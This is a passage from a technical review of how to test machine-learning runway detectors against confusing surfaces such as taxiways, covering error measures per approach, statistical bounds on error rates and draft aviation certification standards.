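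Rendering faults are common enough to matter. LARD 2.0 should have had about 150,000 images, 30,000 from each of five sources, but only about 110,000 remained after cleaning. Some of the removed images had badly degraded or missing runway markings. A set for testing detectors on taxiways would need similar checks on taxiway paint and lights. Using several sources also helps. Bougacha and colleagues compared eleven detectors trained on different combinations of the five sources, and the one trained on all five had the best average score.

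Moss and colleagues suggest flying a sample of the simulated approaches in real life, where it is safe to do so, and comparing the detector's output on the real and simulated images. For confusers, the comparison should include how the detector's output differs within pairs. If simulated glare makes the detector box a taxiway much more often but real glare does not, the simulated glare is probably wrong. Such flights are feasible, since the FAA has flown test approaches to Seattle's taxiway Tango, and investigators at Atlanta repeated the approach with the airport's lights on different settings.

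### Measuring errors by approach

AP pools the boxes from many images, but a crew would experience the errors as events during an approach. Three measures would describe those events better.

Evaluators should count false detections per approach by surface rather than by box. At ten frames a second, a detector that boxes one taxiway for 30 seconds produces 300 false boxes but makes one mistake. A detector that boxes 300 different objects for one frame each makes 300 mistakes, but these are less dangerous if the system ignores boxes that disappear immediately.

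Measuring the share of approaches in which the detector locks onto the wrong surface requires a definition of "locked", such as selecting the same surface for two seconds. The test should report errors involving taxiways, roads and wrong runways separately, because better detection could reduce only the first two.

The correction height is the aircraft's height when the system last had the wrong surface selected. At a typical airliner's rate of descent, a correction at 500 feet leaves about 40 seconds before touchdown, and one at 100 feet leaves about 8. Errors the system never corrects have to stay in the results, with a height of zero. Suppose the system locks on the wrong surface ten times, corrects eight of the errors at 600 feet and never corrects the other two. Averaging only the corrected errors would give a safe-sounding 600 feet, although a fifth of the errors lasted to the ground.

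A detector that never reported anything would score perfectly on the first two measures and would have no errors to correct. The results should therefore also give the share of approaches in which the system found the cleared runway by a set height, such as 500 feet.

### How many approaches are enough?

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent approaches without locking on the wrong surface. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

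$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate is below 0.001, a test therefore needs about 3,000 clean approaches. If there are any errors, it needs more:

| Rate to rule out | Approaches with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

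The bottom row is close to the rough US rate of reported wrong-surface arrivals. Few developers could film 300,000 approaches, so a claim that a detector matches pilots would have to rely largely on simulation.

Testing difficult scenes separately can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose one approach in 100 includes a serious confuser. If a system completes 3,000 approaches with serious confusers without an error, its error rate on them is at most about 0.001, so they add at most about $0.01\times0.001$, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall error rate. This holds only if the one-in-100 figure is right and the tested scenes are typical of the confusers that aircraft meet. Ordinary approaches would still need their own evidence.

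The $3/n$ rule does not apply to a deliberate search for failures, because the approaches it samples are not typical. Moss and colleagues weight their results to allow for this, but caution that the estimate depends heavily on how common they assume each kind of approach to be.

Frames from one approach can't count as separate trials either, because they are nearly identical. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

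$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number per approach and $\rho$ the correlation between errors in the same approach. Ten approaches of 300 frames give 3,000 frames, but with $\rho=0.9$ they are worth only about 11 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 27 percent, not 0.1 percent.

Approaches to the same airport also resemble one another. With 3,000 approaches divided equally among ten airports, even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective number to about 97 and raise the bound to about 3 percent. A test without errors can't be used to estimate the correlation. Counting each airport as one trial is more cautious, and 100 airports without an error would then give a bound of 3 percent.

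For the same reason, rendering all 32 San Francisco combinations on 100 paths would produce 3,200 approaches that are not independent. The test can show which cues mislead the detector at San Francisco, but not how often it would make a mistake across all airports.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The main industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it jointly. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists December 31, 2026.

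Cappi and colleagues applied their reading of the draft to LARD in 2024, so the final text may differ. They concentrated on four requirements for data:

| Requirement | Meaning | What it could require for confusers |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source suits the purpose | Evidence that simulated glare and lights resemble real ones |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD | Examples of every declared type of confuser |
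| Representativeness | The data cover each parameter's range and match its specified distribution | A record of how common each confuser is |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct and unambiguous | Correct outlines and classes for taxiways, roads and closed runways |

The last column shows how the requirements would apply to confusers and is not part of the draft. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison between synthetic and real images to future work, even for ordinary runways.

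Developers could include rare confusers and keep testing representative by using two test sets. One would follow the normal mix of approaches, and the other would concentrate on difficult scenes and be weighted by how often those scenes occur. The draft also provides for unusual data, such as edge cases and novelties, which could include a queue of airliners beside a dark runway.

In its existing guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to show that their data are representative and that testing has left no gaps in the ODD. EASA (2026) has since consulted on a new version that also covers advanced automation, in which a person may be supervising remotely or not present. Comments closed on August 12. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency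 is moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

None of the four data requirements mentions taxiways. They require the data to cover the conditions that the developer has declared in the ODD, so if the ODD described only distance, angle, daylight and runway markings, a dataset could meet all four without any labelled taxiways. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), whose approach is one of the foundations of the joint standard, links the categories of data in an ODD to their possible effects on the whole system. A developer who used that link to trace a landing on a taxiway back to the image would have a reason to include the taxiway's width, spacing and lights in the ODD, and would then have to supply data for each.
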